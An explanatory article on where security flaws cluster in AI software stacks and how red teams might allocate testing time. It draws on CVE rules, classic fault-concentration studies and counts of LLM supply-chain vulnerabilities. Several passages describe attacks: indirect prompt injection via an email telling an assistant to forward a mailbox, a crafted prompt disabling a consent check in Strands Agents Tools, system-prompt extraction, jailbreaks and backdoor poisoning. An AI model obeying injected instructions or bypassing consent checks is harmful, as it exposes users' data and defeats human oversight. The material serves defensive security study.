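# Where vulnerabilities concentrate in AI systems, and where red-teaming should focus

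## The components of an AI system and what counts as a vulnerability

An AI system consists of a machine-learning model and the ordinary software around it. A company that deploys an assistant built on a large language model (LLM, a program trained to continue text) also runs web pages, databases, servers and connectors. Much of this software is open-source code from many teams, and an attacker can target any of it. Some organisations therefore use red-teaming, in which people attack the system with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find.

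Red teams have limited time to test an AI system's many parts. In conventional software, security flaws tend to cluster in a small share of the code. If flaws in AI systems cluster too, a red team might do best to look where earlier flaws were found, or it might only repeat the work of earlier testers. Finding out which requires first mapping the system's parts and reaching some agreement on what counts as a vulnerability.

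### One request, from the chat window and back

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to find this week's emails from a supplier and put the delivery dates in the team calendar. The request passes through half a dozen programs. Each of them trusts some input, which in security means acting on it without checking it. Most of the product names below come from *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which maps 77 open-source projects onto the stages of building and running an LLM.

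The employee types into the front end, a chat page or app such as AnythingLLM, which handles logins and accepts uploaded files. The front end identifies users by the session token in their browser, so anyone who presents a user's token gets that user's access. It also stores everyone's chat history, which in a company can contain a lot of sensitive information.

The next component is the agent runtime, which developers often build with a framework such as LangChain. The runtime assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will read: the company's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the earlier conversation, a description of each available tool, and the new message. It accepts the user identity that the front end supplies. After the model responds, the runtime acts on the output. It has the widest powers of any component in the chain because it can do anything its tools can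 do, usually in the user's name.

A company that buys models from several suppliers may put a model gateway, such as LiteLLM, between its applications and those models. The gateway offers one interface, translates each request into the right supplier's format, and attaches the secret key that the supplier uses for billing. Applications identify themselves to the gateway with separate, less privileged keys. As a result, a single process holds all the supplier keys and handles every prompt.

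If an outside supplier hosts the model, the request leaves the company at this point. If the company runs its own model, the gateway forwards the request to an inference server such as vLLM or Ollama, which loads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) onto graphics processors and returns the output piece by piece. An inference server treats the model files it loads as safe. It often also accepts requests from anyone who can reach its network port, because its operators expected only the gateway to reach it. The server may hold few passwords, but it controls expensive hardware, the weights, and the prompts of every user it is serving.

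The model itself takes text and generates a likely continuation. It has no network connection or keys of its own, but it does have access to the prompt, and a persistent user may get it to reveal any secret a developer wrote there. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises developers to treat prompts as configuration that outsiders can recover.

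To find the supplier's emails, the model outputs a request to search the mailbox. The runtime detects the request, checks whether the user has allowed it, and calls a tool connector. Connectors commonly follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside services. The connector holds a credential for the mailbox and treats the model's search terms as trusted input. It returns the emails, and the runtime adds them to the next prompt.

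An outsider wrote those emails. If one tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox elsewhere, the model may comply. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call it indirect when the text arrives inside a document, web page or email, as here. They distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, though one attack can do both. According to the standard description of the weakness, reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, prompt injection works because a model often has no way to tell malicious instructions in its prompt from legitimate ones.

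After a second pass through the gateway, server and model, and a call to the calendar connector, the answer returns to the front end for display. If the front end treats the answer as web code rather than plain text, a script hidden in it can run in the employee's browser. Wang and colleagues found flaws like this, and others in which unchecked model output reached a database or a command interpreter.

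Hostile text therefore often enters several components away from where it does damage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

### The parts that no request touches directly

Training frameworks, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, run on machines with costly processors and private datasets, and they treat the data and code that engineers download as safe. Experiment trackers keep the history of training runs and may hold credentials for the storage that contains the results. Operations tools such as Lunary monitor deployed models, which may involve logging users' questions and the models' answers.

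Model files can be a vulnerability because some formats, notably Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. Loading a model from an unknown source can therefore mean running that source's code.

Vector databases, such as Qdrant, store passages of text as lists of numbers so that the system can find passages similar in meaning to a query and add them to a prompt. They hold copies of company documents, and the copies do not always keep the access rules of the originals. A user may then retrieve a document that they could not open in the original system, even when the model works as intended.

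### Vulnerabilities and their records

The non-profit MITRE maintains the world's main catalogue of software flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, with backing from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker harms confidentiality by reading data without permission, integrity by altering it, and availability by stopping the system from working. Odd behaviour that has no such effect should not count as a vulnerability. Authorised organisations, including software suppliers, open-source projects and bug-bounty firms, give each vulnerability an identifier and publish a short record of it. They had published more than 67,000 records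 in 2026 by 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

An advisory is the fuller public notice, often on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which maintainers explain a flaw and name the repaired version. Many advisories have a CVE, but not all do. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of types of mistake, such as command injection or path traversal, and a CVE record should use it to classify the flaw. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is and what it achieves. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

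CVE-2026-78379, a vulnerability in Strands Agents Tools, shows how these fit together. The package, from Amazon, supplies tools to AI agents. One tool runs Python code after asking a human for consent. Another runs several tools in a batch, and it passed settings to them without filtering, including one that turns off the consent request. A crafted prompt could therefore run code on the agent's machine without anyone's consent. The CVE record, as reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE, lists the product, the affected versions (all before 0.8.5) and the remedy, which is to upgrade.

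Its summary describes the weakness as a failure to neutralise input used for prompting an LLM, which is the name of weakness type CWE-1427. That label is debatable. The attacker got in through the prompt, but the mistake that undid the consent check was in ordinary code that forwards settings, so another analyst could reasonably have classified it as a missing authorisation check. Studies that count flaws by type depend on hundreds of such choices. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories that mention LLM components, labelled 100 of them by a second scheme, a list of ten LLM risks from the security non-profit OWASP, and concluded that neither scheme alone describes the risk.

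Severity data also have gaps. The US standards institute NIST used to add scores and types to CVE records in its own database. Root.cz's Czech news item *NIST nebude klasifikovat málo závažné zranitelnosti* reports that NIST will now stop doing this for less serious flaws and concentrate on critical software, software the federal government uses, and flaws attackers already exploit.

The rules also affect what a count of CVEs measures. Each independently fixable flaw should get one CVE, so fifty products that share one faulty piece of code share one CVE, while a single product with ten separately fixable flaws should get ten. Software that was never publicly available should get none, so the count leaves out flaws in a company's in-house agent, however serious they are. Insecure default settings generally count, but an assigner may exempt defaults that are well documented and widely known.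 An inference server that ships without a password might therefore never receive a CVE for that if its manual warns of it, however many copies are exposed to the internet.

### Why a model's own failures seldom receive a CVE

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) could identify only one entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, as of September 2022, about a flaw in a machine-learning model. The entry concerned Proofpoint's spam filter. An attacker could build a copy of the filter by observing its verdicts, then use the copy to work out which messages would get through. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes a similar case, in which the firm Skylight Cyber found a flaw in Cylance's malware detector. The CERT coordination centre published a note, but no CVE followed.

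CVEs are hard to apply to AI models partly because they work best when there is a faulty line of code, a corrected version and a customer who must upgrade. When a model complies with a cleverly worded request it should refuse, no particular line of code is at fault. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but a reworded request may still succeed.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for a model CVE: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help people find and fix it. NVIDIA concludes that nearly every known attack fails both tests. A model that repeats memorised training data or yields to an adversarial prompt is computing outputs as designed, and any model that can be accessed without restriction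 is open to the same families of attack.

NVIDIA's analogy is blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents bit by bit through crafted queries. The database answers each query correctly, and the fault lies with the application that let the attacker's text reach it. NVIDIA likewise blames code hidden in pickle files on the software that loads them. It makes an exception when someone deliberately poisons the training data to plant a backdoor, because the resulting weights are a specific, traceable file that users could look up and remove.

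The argument is strong for most of the list and weakest for prompt injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the data separately. An LLM receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so the application's developer has no equivalent remedy and must rely on filters and on limiting what the agent may do. Under CVE Program rules, when products are vulnerable because of a function they borrow from another product, each product that uses it insecurely gets a separate CVE if a secure way to use it exists. Otherwise, the function itself gets a single CVE. NVIDIA in effect assumes that a secure way exists. It is an open question whether one does for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can also send mail.

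Assigners must not base a decision on the type of technology alone, under the rules, which list artificial intelligence as an example. But under another clause, getting past a defence that is imperfect by nature should not usually count as a vulnerability. That clause does not mention AI, but it fits most jailbreaks fairly well.

Others have wanted flaws in models to have identifiers. Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws got CVEs, and thought it might open communication between academic researchers and the people who run the systems. *Building Trust* (2024) proposed that model providers assign CVEs to flaws they recognise as security issues, with recourse to the CVE Program if they refuse. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* recommended a parallel list instead. The CVE Program's AI working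 group surveyed its members on when to assign CVEs and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to January minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook and told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position.

The objection is that a failure with no CVE tends to have no public record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some, but mostly under non-disclosure agreements, and they grade severity themselves using rubrics that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model does let researchers publish once they have agreed the timing.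 The writers are not neutral, since both find jailbreaks or run an organisation that does, and one describes sending SpaceXAI a serious report and getting only an automated reply. They also dispute the premise behind NVIDIA's second test, arguing that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

Even the reports that reach someone are hard to combine. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that some accept only vulnerabilities, some only incidents and some nearly everything, on forms with 7 to 53 fields. It uses "flaw" as a wider term for any behaviour that breaks a safety or security policy, and introduces a single form that can send reports to several recipients. A shared severity scale is at an earlier stage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry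 body, has proposed one for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four criteria, including capability gained and ease of discovery. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

For anyone counting, the upshot is blunt. A tally of CVEs will show very few flaws in models whether models fail rarely or constantly.

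### Two practices called red-teaming

The distinction between model failures and software flaws also applies to testing. In AI companies, red-teaming often means writing prompts to see whether a model will produce harmful output that its developer's policy forbids, such as instructions for building a weapon. Security professionals, who used the term before AI companies did, mean attacking a whole system as an intruder would. They try to reach data or gain control through weaknesses such as an inference server open to the internet or a connector that reads files it should not.

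The two practices overlap in agents. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate attacks that only elicit unsafe text from attacks that change what an application does, and note that the same jailbreak can be the first kind in a chatbot and the second in an agent with tools. Red teams still disagree about which practice deserves more of a tester's time. But the question of how to divide hours between components belongs to the intruder's kind of test, in which the model is one target among several.

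A tester wants to know where flaws exist and where they would do the most harm, but public lists show only where people have reported them. Of the 529 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues analysed, 348 came through huntr, a platform that pays researchers for bugs, so the clusters in that record partly reflect where bounty hunters chose to look. A gateway with few reports may be well built, or nobody may have looked very hard, but in either case a compromise could expose the keys it holds.

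## How concentration is measured, and what conventional software shows

Measuring how flaws cluster requires choosing what to count and what to divide the count by, and either choice can change which component looks worst. Researchers have counted flaws in conventional software since the 1970s, at first ordinary faults and later security flaws. Some have also tried to predict where the next flaws would appear.

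### Measures that disagree

Suppose a system has n components, component i has xᵢ recorded flaws, and the flaws add up to X. The most familiar measure sorts the components from most flaws to fewest and takes the share held by the top k:

Sₖ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / X

Sₖ is the share of a system's flaws found in the k components with the most flaws. The Pareto principle, the common claim that 20% of modules hold 80% of the faults, sets k to a fifth of the modules and puts Sₖ at 80%. Which of two systems is more concentrated can depend on k. Suppose system A has six components with 50, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 10 flaws, and system B has six with 40, 40, 5, 5, 5 and 5. A is more concentrated when k is 1 (50% against 40%), but B is more concentrated when k is 2 (80% against 60%).

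The Lorenz curve shows every value of k at once. It starts with the component that has the fewest flaws, ends with the one that has the most, and plots the share of flaws against the share of components passed so far. Equal counts give a straight diagonal, and unequal counts make the curve sag below it. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve, which works out as

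G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2nX)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of components. In words, it is the average gap between two randomly drawn components, divided by twice the average count. G is 0 when all counts are equal. It reaches 1 − 1/n when one component has every flaw, so a system of four components can never score above 0.75. System A scores 0.33 and system B scores 0.47.

The measures above don't account for the size of each component. To do that, a tester can calculate flaws per thousand lines of code, which is 1,000 × xᵢ divided by the number of lines in component i. A tester can also count root causes instead of records, so that six reports of one mistake count as one. The table shows these measures for four components, using invented figures.

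| Component | Records | Lines of code | Records per 1,000 lines | Root causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | 24 | 400,000 | 0.06 | 8 |
| Model gateway | 18 | 120,000 | 0.15 | 15 |
| Tool connector | 6 | 10,000 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Front end | 2 | 70,000 | 0.03 | 2 |

The server has the most records, the connector has the highest density, and the gateway has the most root causes. Ranking by density is useful for reading code line by line. Ranking by root causes is useful for planning repairs, because a single repair removes all six of the connector's records.

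Real counts differ in the same way. *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2007) traced security advisories for Mozilla, the code base behind Firefox, to the files that developers changed in response. Among the ten components with the most advisories, the one that handles browser windows ranked first, with 14 advisories and 14 bug reports. The component for JavaScript objects had 13 advisories but 24 bug reports. A page-layout component ranked last of the ten by advisories, with six, but second by bug reports, with 17.

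Such gaps can arise because databases count the same flaw differently. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) traces a memory-handling flaw in Firefox 13 through three databases, where it appears as one Mozilla advisory, three bug reports and three CVEs.

### What chance alone would produce

Most components of a large program have no recorded flaws, but this alone doesn't show that flaws cluster. When a program has fewer flaws than components, many components must be clean wherever the flaws fall. A claim of concentration therefore needs a baseline, which is the pattern the same flaws would produce if they were scattered at random.

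Firefox 43 has 6,835 classes, units of code that group data with the functions that use it. For *Vulnerability Prediction Based on Weighted Software Network for Secure Software Building*, Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that traced Mozilla's public advisories to the classes that developers patched and added one to a class's tally each time. The program found 616 classes with at least one flaw. The tallies add up to at least 1,125, counting the 14 classes with "more than 5" as having six each. A flaw patched in several classes counts once in each, so there may be fewer separate vulnerabilities.

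Now scatter 1,125 flaws at random, with every class equally likely to receive each one. The average is λ = 1,125 / 6,835, or about 0.165 flaws per class. The Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that fall independently of each other, then gives the expected number of classes with exactly k flaws:

6,835 × e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

| Flaws in the class | Classes in Firefox 43 | Classes expected by chance |
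|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,219 | 5,798 |
| 1 | 378 | 954 |
| 2 | 98 | 79 |
| 3 | 59 | 4.3 |
| 4 or more | 81 | 0.18 |

If the flaws were scattered at random, 85% of the classes would have none, so the actual 91% is only mildly surprising. The bottom row differs far more from chance. We would expect only one class with four or more flaws in every five or six random scatters, but Firefox has 81. Those 81 make up 1.2% of the classes and hold at least a third of the flaws. In a random scatter, the 81 classes with the most flaws would hold about 15%.

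The Gini coefficient barely reflects this difference. It is 0.94 for the real counts and 0.86 for the random ones, because the clean classes dominate both scores. For the affected classes alone, it is 0.33, compared with 0.07 for the random counts. A Gini score is hard to interpret unless its author says whether it includes clean components. Public lists of AI flaws name only products that have at least one, so a score computed from such a list excludes clean products.

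This baseline is fairly easy to exceed because it assumes that a ten-line class is as likely to contain a flaw as a thousand-line class. If flaws were spread randomly across lines of code, long classes would contain several each, and some of the heavy tail would appear even if no class were badly written.

### Faults in telephone systems

The classic evidence concerns ordinary faults, many of which do not affect security. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) examined two releases of a telephone switching system, the smaller with 140 modules and 1,669 faults. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) repeated the work on five releases of an Ericsson product for mobile networks, and compared the results with the original figures and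 those of an earlier replication on three projects.

In the original study, the worst 20% of modules held 60% of the faults that testers found before release. If 1,669 faults were scattered randomly over 140 modules, the 20% with the most faults would hold about 28%, so chance cannot explain the pattern. In the eight later projects, the worst 20% of modules held between 63% and 80% of the faults. Module size explains part of the concentration, since the worst 20% in the original study contained 30% of the code. Those modules had six times as many faults per module as the rest, but only three and a half times as many per line.

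Faults found after release looked even more concentrated in the two original releases, where 10% of the modules contained all of them in one release and 80% in the other. In the later projects, the worst 10% contained between 39% and 74%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the number of faults, because 10% of 140 modules is always enough to contain 14 faults, even if they are distributed at random.

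The studies conflict on whether modules that have faults before release keep having them afterwards, which matters to a tester deciding where to look next. In the original releases, 93% and 77% of the faults found before release were in modules that had no faults afterwards, which suggests that testing had cleaned up the worst code. In the later projects, that share was between 2% and 36%, so most faults found before release were in modules that also had faults afterwards.

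The difference may come from testing effort, which none of the three studies recorded. A module with many early faults may be badly written, or testers may have spent longer on it and left few faults to find later. Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe a project in which modules that had seemed sound during testing held 94.4% of the faults found in the field. The same developers' next project did not repeat the pattern, which Galinac Grbac and colleagues attribute to uneven review and testing.

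In the five Ericsson releases, a module's length was a poor guide to its total faults. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.06 to 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The usual advice to keep components small is also doubtful. Hatton (1997), in *Reexamining the Fault Density–Component Size Connection*, found that medium-sized components were proportionately more reliable than small or large ones.

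Faults also differ in how much trouble they cause. Hatton recounts an IBM study in which Ed Adams found that about 2% of faults caused most of the failures users saw, while a third caused failures so rarely that they hardly mattered. A module with many faults can therefore cause less trouble than one with a single fault that users keep hitting.

### Security flaws in Mozilla and Debian

Neuhaus and colleagues counted 10,452 components in Mozilla in January 2007, treating each source file and its matching header as one. Only 424 of them, or 4%, had ever needed a security fix. Of those, 292 appeared in one advisory and 132 in more than one.

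They argued that these figures contradict the security folklore that components with past vulnerabilities will probably have more, since most affected components had had only one. But the folklore compares components with and without past flaws, and a histogram of past flaws cannot show which are more likely to have a new one.

In the study's follow-up, developers had changed 149 components in response to new advisories by 24 July 2007. Of these, 81 had already needed a security fix before January and 68 had not. Components with an earlier fix were therefore about 28 times as likely to need a new one within those seven months (about 19%, compared with roughly 0.7% of the others).

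But they were right that past flaws don't predict many of the new ones. Among the newly fixed components, 46% had no previously recorded flaws, so a team that rechecked only components with past flaws would have missed that 46%. The factor of 28 also reflects more than bad code. Large components have more chances to fail in both periods, some repairs are incomplete, and researchers tend to look harder near a recently found flaw.

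Vulnerabilities are spread at least as unevenly across whole packages, which are closer in scale to the components of an AI system. *M-STAR* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2018) counted 10,747 vulnerabilities reported between 2001 and 2016 in Debian, a version of Linux that bundles thousands of programs. Of the 1,159 packages with at least one vulnerability, 540 had only one, while the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had 1,303. The twenty most affected packages had 5,455 between them, about half the total. The average affected package had about nine, so randomly scattered vulnerabilities would not come close to this level of concentration.

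The ranking was fairly stable. The seven packages with the most vulnerabilities in 2015 and 2016 had all been among the nine most affected before then, but their order changed. The Chromium browser had 199 vulnerabilities up to 2014, far fewer than the kernel's 1,159, but over the next two years it had 297 to the kernel's 144. The website system TYPO3 ranked eighteenth over the whole period, with 77 vulnerabilities, but had only one in the last two years.

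The ranking also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of a component. On the Debian list, Firefox is second, the mail program Icedove is fifth, the software layer XULRunner is ninth and the browser suite Iceape is tenth. All four come from Mozilla's code. Together they have 1,551 entries, more than the kernel, but a single flaw in their shared code can appear under several of them. A count by root cause would give a smaller total, and might put the kernel ahead again.

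### Why some code has more flaws

Vulnerabilities are usually expected in code that is large, complex, recently changed or in contact with untrusted input. Shin and Meneely (2009) give reasons for several of these expectations. Complex code is harder to understand and test. Code that is tightly connected to other parts may receive input whose origin is difficult to trace. Each change, or "churn", brings a new chance of error. Groups of developers who edit the same file but otherwise rarely work together may not share security habits.

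They tested 28 measures of these properties on Firefox and on Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel. In both programs, 24 of them distinguished files that had needed a security fix from files that had not. But several of the measures are totals for a file, such as the number of functions or changed lines. Long files score high on these, so the result does not show that complexity or change matters independently of length.

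The evidence linking software complexity to vulnerabilities is mixed. *On the Relationship Between Software Complexity and Security* (Alenezi and Zarour, 2020), a review of the field, cites a study of 52 Firefox releases that found a correlation of slightly more than 0.5 between the two, and a Microsoft study that found no significant connection. *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (Nagappan, Ball and Zeller, 2006) found that complexity correlated with failures after release in five Microsoft systems, but no single set of complexity measures was the best predictor in all of them.

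Neuhaus and colleagues found no link between complexity and vulnerabilities in Mozilla, and looked instead at the kind of work each component does. The four components with the most advisories all handle scripts, the small programs that web pages send to a browser. The browser has to run this untrusted code without letting it reach the rest of the computer, and Mozilla's developers had repeatedly fixed flaws that let it escape.

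A component imports another file when it needs the services described there, so its imports show roughly what work it does. Of the 14 components that imported a file called nsNodeUtils.h, 13 had needed a security patch. The researchers stress that importing the file does not cause the flaw. They hypothesize that some kinds of work are riskier than others, and that components doing risky work tend to import the same files.

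Debian's list fits this explanation. Besides browsers, it includes Wireshark, which decodes network traffic, and ImageMagick, which opens image files. Both routinely process data that an attacker may have written. But many researchers also examine these popular programs, so the package counts cannot show whether the programs contain more vulnerabilities than others or researchers have just found more of them.

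Mozilla's files contain 9,481 different imports, so some will appear linked to vulnerabilities by chance. Neuhaus and colleagues used statistical tests to discard weak patterns, but a more demanding check is whether the patterns can identify the vulnerable components in a set that the analyst held back.

### Forecasting the next flaw

Forecasts of which modules will be most faulty usually do worse than rankings made after the faults are known. In *Predicting fault-prone software modules in telephone switches*, a study of 130 modules, the worst 20% of modules held 60% of the faults, while the 20% picked by a model from design documents held 47%. A random 20% would be expected to hold 20% of the faults.

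Neuhaus and colleagues trained a model to flag vulnerable components in Mozilla, using either the components' imports or the functions they call. They trained it on two-thirds of the components and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this with 40 random splits. The version that used imports flagged 45% of the vulnerable components on average. In the version that used function calls, 70% of the components it flagged were vulnerable.

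They also calculated how much this helps a tester, assuming that an hour spent on a component always reveals whether it is vulnerable. If V of m components are vulnerable, a tester who picks components at random finds an average of T × V/m vulnerable ones in T hours. A tester who picks only flagged components finds an average of T × p, where p is the share of flagged components that are vulnerable. With Mozilla's figures, 100 hours of testing would find about four vulnerable components at random, and 65 among flagged components if p is 0.65. Real testing is slower and less certain, so the ratio between the two numbers is more useful than either number alone.

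Because vulnerable code is rare, a model can catch most vulnerable files and still raise mostly false alarms. Shin and Meneely report that their models caught over 80% of the vulnerable files while wrongly flagging fewer than 25% of the others, but fewer than 1.4% of files in either program were vulnerable. At those limits, 140 of every 10,000 files would be vulnerable, and a model would catch 112 of them and raise 2,465 false alarms, so only about one flagged file in 23 would contain a vulnerability. The models cut the number of files to inspect by over 71%, but the number of lines by only a little over 28%, because the flagged files were longer than average.

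Wei and colleagues tested their best model, a neural network, on equal numbers of vulnerable and clean classes from Firefox 43, and 91% of the classes it flagged were vulnerable. In the full program, only 9% of classes are vulnerable. If the model's error rates stayed the same across all 6,835 classes, it would flag about 556 vulnerable classes and 571 clean ones. Slightly less than half of the flagged classes would be vulnerable, which is still more than five times the share expected from choosing classes at random.

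Timing is a more serious problem. In these data, a component counts as "clean" if nobody has reported a flaw in it yet. A random split also mixes old and new reports, so a model can learn from flaws disclosed in 2006 and then get credit for "predicting" one from 2004, when a tester would not have had the later reports. In a realistic test, researchers pick a date, train the model only on flaws disclosed by then, label all other components clean (including those later found to be vulnerable), and score the model on flaws disclosed afterwards. Budde, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) insist in *Forecasting the risk of software choices* that the data used to predict a vulnerability must contain no information about its later disclosure.

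Saarland University published a list of ten Mozilla components that the model of Neuhaus and colleagues ranked as most likely to be vulnerable, and later reported that five of them had since needed security fixes. That proportion is far above Mozilla's base rate, but ten components are too few to show how well the method would work in general.

Vulnerability forecasts would be most useful for new projects, but these have little history, so a model would have to learn from other projects. Budde and colleagues write that measures such as complexity and churn have not been able to predict vulnerabilities in general applications. They expect that identifying individual vulnerable pieces of code will remain infeasible in practice for methods that do not learn from the project itself.

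They think forecasts are more realistic for whole libraries, the reusable packages that developers build programs from. Using data on 1,255 CVEs and 768 Java libraries, they estimate from the history of comparable libraries how likely a library is to have a CVE disclosed within a given time after its release. They then combine the estimates for every library a program depends on.

Budde and colleagues use Jira, a widely used bug tracker, as their example. In August 2021 its developers released two versions that kept an old copy of the XStream library, although a newer one was available. Someone then disclosed a vulnerability, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, that affected every version of XStream except the newest. By then the old copy was about three months old and, according to the model, approaching the age at which a disclosure was most likely, so following the model would have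 meant updating. The researchers chose the case with hindsight, so it illustrates the method but does not test it. Still, a red team dividing its hours between an inference server, a gateway and a set of connectors is also choosing between whole components, and does not need to know in advance which file contains the flaw.

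## Where disclosed vulnerabilities fall across AI software

Counts of known flaws can help a red team choose between whole components. The fullest count for AI software comes from Wang and colleagues, who mapped LLM projects onto the stages of building and running a model. Inference servers, gateways and connectors account for fewer than one in twelve of the flaws recorded. That share is surprisingly small, because these components handle most requests and hold some of the most valuable keys.

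### The count by component

Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for LLM projects with more than 1,000 stars, more than 30 issues and an update within the past year. They removed tutorials and other irrelevant results by hand, leaving 567 repositories. They gathered 4,157 vulnerability reports from the CVE list, GitHub's advisory database, the bounty platform huntr and four security companies. After keeping only the 2023 and 2024 reports about LLM infrastructure and merging duplicates, they had 597.

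Two researchers read each report and labelled the affected component and the cause. On the first tenth of the reports, their agreement scored 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They revised their guidelines and scored 0.91 on the next tenth. A third researcher settled the remaining disputes. The team dropped reports that were off-topic or had too little detail to analyse, which left 529 flaws.

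| Component | Recorded flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and front ends | 210 | 39.7% |
| Logging and operations tools | 124 | 23.4% |
| Training frameworks | 67 | 12.7% |
| Orchestration frameworks (such as LangChain) | 33 | 6.2% |
| Model serving | 21 | 4.0% |
| Data indexing | 21 | 4.0% |
| Model gateways | 10 | 1.9% |
| Retrieval tools | 9 | 1.7% |
| Vector databases | 8 | 1.5% |
| Data pipelines | 8 | 1.5% |
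| Model inference | 7 | 1.3% |
| Quantization (shrinking a model's weights) | 7 | 1.3% |
| Plugins and external tools | 4 | 0.8% |

Front ends and operations tools hold 63% of the flaws, partly because they make up 32 of the 77 projects, but also because they average more flaws per project, at 10.4. Model serving, inference, gateways and plugins together average 3.0, with 42 flaws in 14 projects, and the other 31 projects average 4.9.

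The study has two versions, with small discrepancies that don't affect the ranking. The earlier version lists 75 projects, and the later one reports 266 application-layer flaws in its text but 265 in its table.

Front ends may be vulnerable partly because they take input directly from users. Wang and colleagues also note that many frameworks are designed to run on a secure local network, but many people put them on the open internet. Operations platforms have the added difficulty of giving administrators, developers and end users different levels of access. In Lunary, for example, people removed from an organisation could still read and edit its prompt templates.

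The table's categories overlap. LocalAI, for example, counts as a front end but also runs models. Moving its ten flaws to the serving, inference, gateway and plugin group would raise that group's count from 42 to 52, still only a tenth of the total. Some of the smaller categories contain a single project, so their figures describe one product rather than a type of software. The study covers only open-source projects, which leaves out the closed systems that many companies use.

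More importantly, the huntr reports stop on 5 October 2024, and Anthropic released MCP the following month. The four flaws listed under plugins and external tools therefore can't be used to judge the connectors that companies run today.

### A few projects supply most of the flaws

A few projects account for many of the flaws in the table by component. AnythingLLM, a chat front end, had 49. MLflow, which tracks experiments, and Lunary had 44 each, and the training framework PaddlePaddle had 41. If MLflow and Lunary both count as operations tools, as their purpose suggests, they account for 88 of that category's 124 flaws. Without them, the category would fall to 36, below training frameworks. Training frameworks would themselves fall to 26, below orchestration frameworks, without PaddlePaddle. Front ends would still rank first without AnythingLLM, with 161.

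Ten of the 75 projects in the earlier version hold at least 270 of the 529 flaws (51%). If the flaws were spread at random across the 75 projects, the ten most affected would hold about 22%, so chance cannot explain the clustering. At least 490 of the 567 repositories had no flaw in the data, which chance also cannot explain, since spreading the 529 flaws at random would leave only about 223 without one. Flaws were similarly uneven across Debian's packages.

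Some of these records are repeats. Wang and colleagues found fixes for 300 of the flaws, and about 8% of those fixes failed, which led to 34 recurring vulnerabilities. Counting by root cause would therefore give a lower total. Testers also have good reason to recheck old fixes.

A later dataset might have shown whether the clustering persists. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* covers 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, which affect 133 packages. Its researchers sorted the packages by how closely they depend on LLMs, but they give totals only for whole groups:

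| Type of package | Packages | Advisories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built around LLMs (vLLM, LangChain, LiteLLM) | 84 | 226 | 2.7 |
| Often used with LLMs (Milvus, Keras) | 16 | 34 | 2.1 |
| Unrelated to LLMs in purpose | 33 | 35 | 1.1 |

In the bottom row, nearly every package must have exactly one advisory. In the top row, the advisories could be distributed in almost any way. Each of the 84 packages might have two or three, or one package might have more than a hundred. LLM packages had more advisories on average than the others, partly because the researchers searched advisories for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". That search would find nearly every advisory for an LLM package, but only the occasional one for a general library.

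### Who did the looking

Of the 529 flaws Wang and colleagues studied, 348 (66%) were reported through huntr, a bug bounty platform. Searching some components more thoroughly than others can badly distort such a count. Suppose two components contain 100 flaws each, and bounty hunters have found 40 in one and 5 in the other. The better-tested component would look eight times worse on the public record.

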